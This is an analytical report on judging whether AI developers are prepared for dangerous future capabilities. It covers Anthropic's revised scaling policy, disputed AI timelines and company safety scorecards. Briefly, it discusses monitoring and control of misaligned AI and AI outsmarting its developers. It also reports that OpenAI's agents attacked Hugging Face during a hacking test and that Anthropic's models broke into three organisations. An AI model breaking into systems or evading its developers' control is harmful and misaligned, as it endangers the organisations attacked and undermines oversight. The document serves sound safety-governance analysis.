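Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". By its own dates, it may have such systems before it has finished strengthening its security. If "early 2027" means the first quarter, the company-wide security goal is due three to six months after these systems could arrive. Early 2027 is the early end of what Anthropic thinks possible, so the goal may still be met in time. The company also expects to finish only "most" of its goals by then and does not list this one among them.

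The monitoring goal has a similar gap. The goal for 1 January is to move "toward" a state in which Anthropic records all critical development work and uses AI to look for threats. Its policy says that it will achieve that state once AI can automate research, so Anthropic could meet its January goal without having reached that state.

A developer could meet every goal on its roadmap and still be unprepared. In the procedure above, the assessor derives the safeguards from the threat, but Anthropic chose its goals largely by asking what it could achieve. Karnofsky writes that this is incompatible with the old approach of deriving goals from what would keep risk low. For research automation, an assessor should therefore treat Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, including SL4, as the requirement and use the Roadmap to measure progress towards it. Anthropic has not claimed that finishing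 its security work on 1 July 2027 would achieve SL4.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

A late safeguard is less dangerous if the developer will wait for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were late, although a footnote allowed exceptions when rivals were less careful.

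Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment and introduced the Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

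Karnofsky begins his defence by arguing that a policy works best when it motivates staff with targets they can reach with effort. Anthropic's earlier requirement to resist jailbreaks was such a target, and he thinks the company would not have become as resistant without it, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Protection against states was too remote a goal to motivate staff in this way. They could either gamble on measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

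He also thinks the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects its risk assessments to be more honest when no conclusion triggers a pause.

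Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. Nine months after Anthropic stopped claiming that, without stronger safeguards, the risk of biological misuse was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last, and fears that a company that paused in the meantime would seem to be raising a false alarm while its rivals took advantage.

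Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic sets the goals, can change them, and decides whether its own safety arguments are strong enough, so outsiders have to trust it. He also objects that nothing in the new policy requires the company to pass a test before it releases a model, and he worries that a company with no commitment to pause will not maintain the practical ability to do so. This matters for preparedness because a developer may have to prepare in advance to stop safely, for example by arranging how it would serve customers from older models and what its researchers would do in the meantime.

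Anthropic's planned safeguards for research automation are better security, monitoring, alignment assessments and tests of its filters. Mowshowitz considers these worthwhile, but his most serious objection is that they miss the central danger, which is that AI could improve itself so quickly that it outsmarts its developers. If he is right, Anthropic could complete its plan on time and still be unprepared.

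In October, Anthropic partly acknowledged this by adding a goal. By 15 January 2027, it will publish proposals for how policymakers could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it has decided not to. It can meet the goal without proposing anything, and any proposals would be for governments to act on.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI view the new policy more favourably in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They agree that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also find the Roadmap more useful to outsiders than the old policy's higher safety standards, which Anthropic never clearly defined. Their main complaint is that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They suggest that it commit to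 minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, which would also give an assessor better evidence of whether it will bear the cost.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have paused. If so, it has given up a real protection; if not, the old commitment offered mostly false reassurance, though it may still have put useful pressure on staff. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in 2026, which shows that a company with strong rivals will sometimes stop. But that pause came after a serious incident and was far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thinks state-proof security might take. An assessor of Anthropic should not assume that the company will delay a model whenever a safeguard is late.

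### When present conduct is evidence about the future

Stein-Perlman studied the companies' existing safeguards although he thought almost all the risk would come from later models. He reasoned that stopping ordinary misuse and keeping out criminal hackers are much easier than keeping out states or controlling misaligned AI. A company that struggles with the easier tasks is therefore unlikely to manage the harder ones.

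The inference is much weaker in the other direction. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers will be able to handle a hard task in two years, and that an assessor gives all 100 an easier one today. Of the 20, 19 pass. Of the other 80, 56 pass, because the task is easy. The assessor now knows the following:

| Result today | Developers | Will handle the hard task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 75 | 19 | 25% |
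| Fail | 25 | 1 | 4% |

In an invented example, passing the easy task raises the chance that a developer will handle the hard one only from 20% to 25%, while failing it lowers the chance to 4%. A similar pattern holds whenever nearly every developer that can do the hard task, and many that can't, can do the easy one.

A failure is evidence that a developer is off track only if its cause is likely to persist. In 2025, xAI claimed that it could keep motivated criminals from stealing its models. Stein-Perlman noted that news came out the same day that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. Carelessness with data would also endanger model weights, so the accident counts against xAI's claim. A failure counts for less if the company had good reasons to give the task low priority, or has since fixed the cause.

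When Anthropic filtered for biological weapons, it failed to consider its contractors' platforms. This matters for its goal of monitoring all its AI development, which it cannot meet without knowing where that development takes place. The goal may still be achievable, but an assessor should check whether Anthropic now has a complete list of those places before believing that it has nearly met the goal.

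Anthropic's success against jailbreaks is a good example of a developer passing an assessment. Karnofsky regards it as proof that a public goal can get a company to do difficult safety work across many departments, and some of that experience should carry over. The success is little evidence of whether Anthropic could keep out a state attacker, which would require measures that he considers incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly.

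Passing a test is stronger evidence when it requires the same kind of sacrifice as the harder task. Filters annoy some customers and take engineering time, but they do not slow researchers down much, as isolated networks probably would. If Anthropic moves its most capable models and the people who train them into such networks, and accepts the slower pace while rivals move ahead, that will be far better evidence of preparedness than its prototypes.

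## Working with disputed forecasts and threat models

The assessor in the hospital example judged the developer to be six months late because they expected its models to be able to break into hospital networks in 18 months. An assessor who expected this to take 42 months would have concluded from the same files that the developer was comfortably on track. Every preparedness verdict depends on assumptions like this one, and informed people disagree about most of them.

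### The assumptions behind a verdict

The arrival date depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. If new models do a growing share of the research, a date extrapolated from past progress will be later than the actual one.

The assessor also has to decide which threats matter. Someone more worried about a misaligned model than about thieves might call the developer unprepared even after it had finished all 12 of its security milestones.

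The assessor estimated when the safeguards would be ready by assuming that the developer would keep working at the same pace. Anthropic's plan for isolated research networks took six months instead of six weeks, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

Finally, the developer may respond to what rivals and governments do, since some safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls it generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists. But if several companies measure themselves against the least careful one, a single bad release could lower standards at all of them. A government could prevent this by imposing the same minimum on everyone, so the assessor may also need a view about politics.

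An assessment of current risk doesn't need a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but it does need a threat model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks deserve priority. An assessor who tests a model only for help with biological weapons could report a low risk when the model can already break into hospital computer systems. People can dispute the choice of threats when assessing either current risk or preparedness, but for current risk, once they agree on a threat, they can test whether today's model is capable of it.

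### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will take over programming. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their favourite method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

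5 × log2(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift very well. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound is about 1.04, based on a METR study that METR itself thought biased downwards, and would push the date back to about April 2030. So people who agree about the growth rate and the endpoint can differ by two and a half years because they disagree about how useful AI is today.

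Kokotajlo has become somewhat more confident because two other methods, based on revenue and METR's time horizons, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead thought the group's model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a new law or a long pause would make the dates later.

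A much larger panel gives much later dates, though for a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

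The panel's shorter-range forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for reaching eight hours. At METR's doubling times of four to seven months, going from three hours to eight would take six to ten months, so 2030 makes sense only if progress slows sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

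The 2050 date could still be right, because a system could complete long programming tasks yet fail to match strong professionals in every office job. But an assessor should not treat the panel's median as a cautious estimate of when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

An assessor who quotes only the median leaves out how widely the forecasts vary. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Consulting one expert would miss the disagreement, and asking each expert for a single date would miss the uncertainty.

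### Will AI research accelerate itself?

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a condition for this instead of a date. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. In their account, progress accelerates without any additional researchers or computing power if

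r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is e, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1, and they put c at about 6.5. Progress would then accelerate by itself only if e exceeded 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate e from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported after models had gained 16 points. This gives 9% per point, which is below that threshold. They think the engineers overestimated the speed-up, but also that e is rising.

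The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so an e of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note for METR, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

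An assessor therefore can't treat the 9% figure as evidence that arrival dates are safely far off. But acceleration wouldn't necessarily bring every danger closer. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI might improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but slowly at messier work. Hacking a simulated network is easy to check, so this kind of narrow acceleration is a greater concern for cyber risk than for risks that depend on laboratory skill.

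Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a different event in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He wrote in May that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, and he thought this might happen first with a model well behind the frontier. This would not meet the condition above if the successor were no better at research.

| Source | Event | Forecast or finding | What it assumes |
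|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | 60% by January 2030 | Development goes as fast as technically feasible |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI progress accelerates without growth in other inputs | Probably not happening yet | Rough estimates of r, e and c |
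| Clark | A model trains its successor from start to finish | Within a year or two of May 2026 | The first case may not be a frontier model |

Even forecasts that use the same word can refer to different events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. That is 17 years earlier than the date given by the panel's median expert, but Metaculus defines AGI differently. Its definition requires skill with robots but not the ability to carry out long projects.

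Once he allows for AI also speeding up the production of computer hardware, Halstead considers it quite unlikely that more than five years would pass between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Someone could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 if they thought the remaining steps would take two decades. Because Halstead expects a much shorter gap, he still disagrees with the panel after the definitions are sorted out.

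### The milestone programme under other assumptions

In the hospital example, suppose the assessor makes the judgement in December 2026. At its present pace, the developer will need 24 months to finish its eight remaining milestones. The table shows what happens if the capability arrives two years later than the assessor expected, if the remaining milestones take twice as long, or if both happen.

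| Time needed for the remaining milestones | Capability arrives in mid-2028 | Capability arrives in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months, to December 2028 | About 6 months late | About 18 months to spare |
| 48 months, to December 2030 | About 30 months late | About 6 months late |

Doubling the remaining work changes the result by two years, as much as moving the arrival date by two years. An assessor could therefore learn as much here by studying the work as by studying the arrival date, which is what people tend to argue about when they discuss preparedness. The work is also easier to investigate, because the assessor can ask to see the developer's plans, budgets and record of missed deadlines.

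If all four combinations are equally likely, the developer is probably late, since it is late in three of them. The average delay of six months is misleading, because having 18 months to spare in one case does not protect hospitals in the case where the safeguards are 30 months late.

But the four combinations may not be equally likely. If the capability arrives early because AI has become very good at programming, the developer's security staff will have the same help. AI might write monitoring software much faster than usual, but it will not do much to speed up the construction of a guarded data centre. An assessor should ask which of the remaining milestones consist of software before deciding how likely the capability is to arrive early while the work is slow.

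### Whether to act before the evidence is in

If experts can't agree whether a developer has 18 months to spare or is 30 months late, it isn't obvious that anyone should act on a preparedness verdict. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are sceptical of acting on such forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they advocate resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

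Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean strengthening the parts of society that an attacker would have to get past. Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists better email filters, stronger cybersecurity and screening of orders for biological materials as examples. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk" because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They also doubt that anyone can assign useful probabilities to AI catastrophes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains that insurers can base their prices on records of past losses, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

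Their scepticism is narrower than their title might suggest. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they object to aggressive AI safety laws but not to laws against the harms of existing systems.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes, among other things, that one can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority. A good reason to agree is that any unprecedented disaster is speculative until it happens, so waiting for confirmation could mean waiting until the disaster has occurred.

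Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that acting on a speculative threat can create real risks. If governments restrict advanced AI to a few companies, a failure at one of them could affect everyone, and defenders elsewhere would lack good tools. Email filters and well-protected hospitals are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a misaligned model. This is a strong argument for building resilience but a less persuasive one for relying on it alone, since hospitals need time to improve their defences and some harms leave no chance to recover.

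They also rely on a forecast of their own. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." This is a judgment about how prepared society as a whole is, and it is much easier to defend if AI's transformative effects will take decades, as he also states in the slides.

The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is the wrong focus. The critic thinks they may well be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but that the important question is whether AI might be far more transformative than any earlier technology. An assessor of preparedness should take this point seriously, because if there is a 20% chance that the hospital capability arrives in mid-2028, the developer should prepare for it even if the most likely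 date is 2040.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies underestimate how much they don't know. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, but the views in the paper are their own. They reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in force in early 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

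Collman and colleagues mainly object that a framework built on a list of known threats treats everything missing from the list as negligible. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model with substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but not a lack of understanding as a reason to leave it out.

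They want developers to estimate the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it, or fail to contain it. Suppose a developer is 90% confident of getting each step right, and the three are independent. The chance that it gets all three right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A developer that considers each step separately may feel quite safe despite a roughly 27% chance that at least one fails.

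Collman and colleagues argue that risk estimates are worth publishing even if they are guesses that critics will call wrong. They say that drawing such criticism is "to some extent, the whole point", because a published guess gives critics something to correct, whereas the existing frameworks contain hidden guesses that nobody can examine. They add that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure even for difficult missions. Where understanding is poor, they say, an honest estimate will have a wide range.

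Some details are out of date because the companies have revised their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, now publishes ratings of the remaining risk, although a rating of "low" still doesn't give readers a number. The concern about incomplete lists has held up. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its contractors' platforms for almost a year because nobody had put them on the list.

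A precise probability of catastrophe would be misleading, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but an assessment that leaves it out still relies on a guess, as the MIRI researchers point out. Oxford University's AI governance initiative (AIGI, 2025) suggests a workable compromise, using numbers for risks that can be modelled and systematic scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably large. In the hospital example, the assessor could put numbers on the remaining milestones and use scenarios for what criminals would do with a stolen model.

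In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, which may frustrate officials who want to know what to do. The best argument for this approach is that people who disagree about policy can accept the report as a common starting point. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan one of its senior advisers, although it does not necessarily represent either's views.

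Acting early is worthwhile if P × L is greater than C, where P is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss that early action would then prevent, and C is the cost of acting early. If L is 100 times C, a probability just above 1% is enough. The MIRI researchers think L could be human extinction, which would justify very large costs even at a small P. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate P, and think advocates of drastic measures underestimate C. Waiting for more evidence improves the estimate of P, but early action may no longer be possible if the wait is longer than the lead time allows.

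### Reaching a verdict anyway

An assessor can write something useful without settling these disputes, for example by publishing a break-even date. In the hospital example, the verdict could be, "This developer is on track if the capability arrives after December 2028. If its remaining milestones take twice as long as planned, it is on track only if the capability arrives after December 2030."

Readers can then supply their own forecasts. Someone who accepts Halstead's estimate, and expects the hospital capability to arrive no later than an Automated Coder, would conclude that a developer working at half the planned pace has at least a 60% chance of being late. Someone who ties the capability to AGI and trusts the expert panel would see little reason for concern, because the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. But that second reader would need a reason to believe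 that a model can't break into a hospital until it matches professionals in every office job.

A verdict with a dozen conditions is hard to use. The assessor should vary each assumption over the range of informed opinion and state only the assumptions that change the verdict. For example, if forecasters disagree over whether a capability will arrive in March or June 2028, and the developer won't be ready by either date, the report can leave out the disagreement.

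Break-even dates are less useful when people disagree about what will happen as well as when. The assessor can then describe several scenarios. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress until 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. But scenarios that differ only in the speed of progress would miss other important possibilities, such as a rival publishing the weights of an equally capable model. Criminals would then no longer need to steal this developer's copy. Hospitals would still be in danger even if all 12 milestones were finished on time, and their own defences would matter far more.

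The assessor should also keep facts apart from forecasts, so that a reader who rejects a forecast can still use the facts. It is a fact that the developer has finished four milestones and that a hired hacker failed to get past them. The 24 months of remaining work is an estimate, and the arrival of the capability in mid-2028 is a forecast. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He thinks the two probably need very different skills, and is not convinced that any one organisation should do both. He also expects most of the relevant facts to come from the company, so a report should make clear which ones an outsider has checked.

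Some measures are worth taking in every scenario. A developer that secures its weights against criminals will also protect its trade secrets, and a hospital with good backups can recover from ordinary ransomware. The developer should also start early on milestones that cost little to begin but take a long time to finish, such as getting planning permission for a guarded building. Starting early may save several months if the capability arrives in mid-2028, and the developer will have lost little if it arrives in mid-2030.

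However, this method favours cheap measures. Long pauses in development and protection against attacks by states are so expensive that they may be worthwhile only if progress is fast, so a plan limited to what everyone supports would leave them out. Some measures called resilience are also useful only in certain scenarios. Wide access to powerful models helps defenders if AI remains a normal technology, but if it does not, developers cannot recall the weights they have published.

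For the expensive measures, the assessor can write down in advance which observations would change the verdict. At the planned pace, the developer will finish one milestone every three months and have eight by December 2027. At half that pace, it will have six. The assessor could commit to treating six or fewer as evidence for the slower estimate, under which the developer would be about 30 months late for a capability arriving in mid-2028. In December 2027, the developer would have only about six months left to decide whether to delay the training that produces that capability.

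Forecasters have named some observations that would change their minds about arrival dates. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, one reply says that clearly faster-than-exponential growth in METR's time horizons would point to much shorter timelines. It says a solid trend in coding uplift would be even better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

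The assessor should choose observations that both sides interpret in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because some of them think the scores are weak evidence about timing. Another high score will not persuade those people, but a controlled experiment measuring how much faster a company's researchers work with each new model might.

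Cunningham and colleagues would like such an experiment. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An assessor and a developer could agree that the developer will move all its arrival dates earlier if a one-point gain on the Capabilities Index ever raises research productivity by 15%. A lower trigger would be safer because the 15% figure is so uncertain.

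*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without it. Developers would therefore need to measure the feedback directly rather than wait for progress to speed up. The measurements would include how much of each improvement carries over to the next model and how long each development cycle takes.

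## What company scorecards measure, and whether readiness scores predict performance

A minister comparing several AI companies may not have time to weigh a set of break-even dates for each. Scorecards condense a company's safety work into a single grade or percentage. Shlegeris puts them among the few assessments that address both present and later risks, so a reader who sees only the final grade can't tell which it mostly reflects.

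### The Future of Life Institute's index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sorts the indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

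The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

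Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs. (The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits the way it rounds the other scores.) Meta got a D+, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Because each domain counts for one sixth, the overall grade hides large changes in a single domain. If Anthropic raised its Existential Safety grade from D+ to A, its overall score would rise by about 0.45 points. If its Current Harms grade fell from B- to F, the score would fall by about the same amount, and Anthropic would still get a C.

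### How the order depends on the question

The domain grades are more informative:

| Company | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

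Anthropic scores clearly higher than OpenAI on Current Harms, but the two have the same grade on Existential Safety. Among lower-ranked companies, Z.ai scores a full grade point above Meta on Current Harms and a full grade point below it on Safety Frameworks.

The reviewers had good reasons for both results. Under Current Harms, one of them cited incidents with Meta's sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding against the company over children's safety. But Meta has published a safety framework, and reviewers praised its threat modelling. Z.ai has published none, and earned its D- by signing general commitments and having a dedicated safety team. A school choosing a chatbot might therefore prefer Z.ai, while a regulator worried about how each company would treat a much more dangerous model would have more to assess at Meta.

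The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so one person can noticeably change a domain's average. If five people grade a domain and one changes a D to a B, the average rises by 0.4 points, more than the gap between a C and a C+.

### What the two domains leave out

The Current Harms domain covers much less than a current-risk assessment would. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks. The others concern privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, military use, and the company's response to serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute wants readers to treat benchmark performance as a minimum, because harms such as dependence on chatbots are hard to measure and to attribute to one company.

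An assessor of current risk would also want to know whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The index counts tests of dangerous capabilities under Risk Assessment, where reviewers grade how thoroughly a company tests its models. A company that tested thoroughly could get an A even if the tests showed that its model was extremely dangerous. The index also puts the monitoring of models inside the company under Existential Safety, although this monitoring is a safeguard against a current risk.

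A low grade does not necessarily mean high risk, because risk also depends on what the models can do. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. A company with weak safeguards and a weak model may pose a lower risk of catastrophe today than a company with better safeguards and a much stronger model.

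Existential Safety looks closer to a preparedness assessment, since the institute defines it as preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy, internal monitoring and control, safety research, and support for outside researchers. But none of them compares when a capability might arrive with how long it would take to build a safeguard. The three leading companies scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers, even though the reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy. In the hospital example, a developer with excellent published research could get a respectable grade and still have criminals steal its weights.

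The domain also excludes nearer dangers, so a company could be unprepared for next year's hacking threat while its researchers make real progress on superintelligence.

The reviewers' grades also reflect their own threat models. One argued against relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Another thought alignment was inadequate as the main strategy because some of the worst harms so far came from models too willing to please their users. Someone who expected either approach to succeed might reasonably have given higher grades. Shlegeris described this difficulty with preparedness, and it is harder to spot in a letter grade than in a written argument.

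Neither domain covers how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The index acknowledges that it generally cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also has to assume that official company reports are true.

### Rating the written promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates what companies have put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

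In the March 2026 version, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do that part well.

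Several of these weaknesses matter directly for preparedness. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. For measures against loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A detailed framework is useful evidence of readiness because it gives outsiders something to check. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has already named the safeguard it will need and the person who will decide is also likely to waste less time when the threat appears.

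But a company at the median could nearly triple its score by copying its rivals' best clauses, without hiring anyone or building anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its document. Anthropic had the highest score despite the long gap in its biological-weapons filters, and it has since dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards are late. A high score may therefore reflect promises that the company withdraws before they matter.

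A low score is somewhat more informative, since a company that has thought carefully about a danger can usually write down what it plans to do. But the threat of fines gives even a well-prepared company a reason to write vaguely.

Agreement between SaferAI and the institute should not add much confidence. The institute's reviewers decide the grades for Safety Frameworks themselves, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence.

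### Too few companies for a test

Comparing these scores with what happens later would help show whether they measure readiness. No published study appears to have done this for AI companies, and it would be hard to do well. There has been no AI catastrophe to use as the outcome, and there are few companies to compare. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. With nine companies, it has to be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a study would probably miss a useful but moderate relationship.

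Smaller incidents can be a misleading test of whether safety grades predict performance. The index ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, and the institute stopped collecting evidence for it 38 days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. An analyst who compared only grades and known break-ins might conclude that better safety work causes more break-ins.

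A more plausible explanation is that these two companies run some of the most capable agents and also went looking for incidents. A company that looked less hard could have had similar break-ins and never found out. The index deserves some credit for its earlier recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. But the breach happened during a test of hacking ability, which is not quite the danger this recommendation addressed.

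### Pandemic scores meet a pandemic

Public health researchers have faced the same question with far more data. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index measures countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index, which uses 140 questions to assess 195 countries. They published it in October 2019, around the time COVID-19 began to spread.

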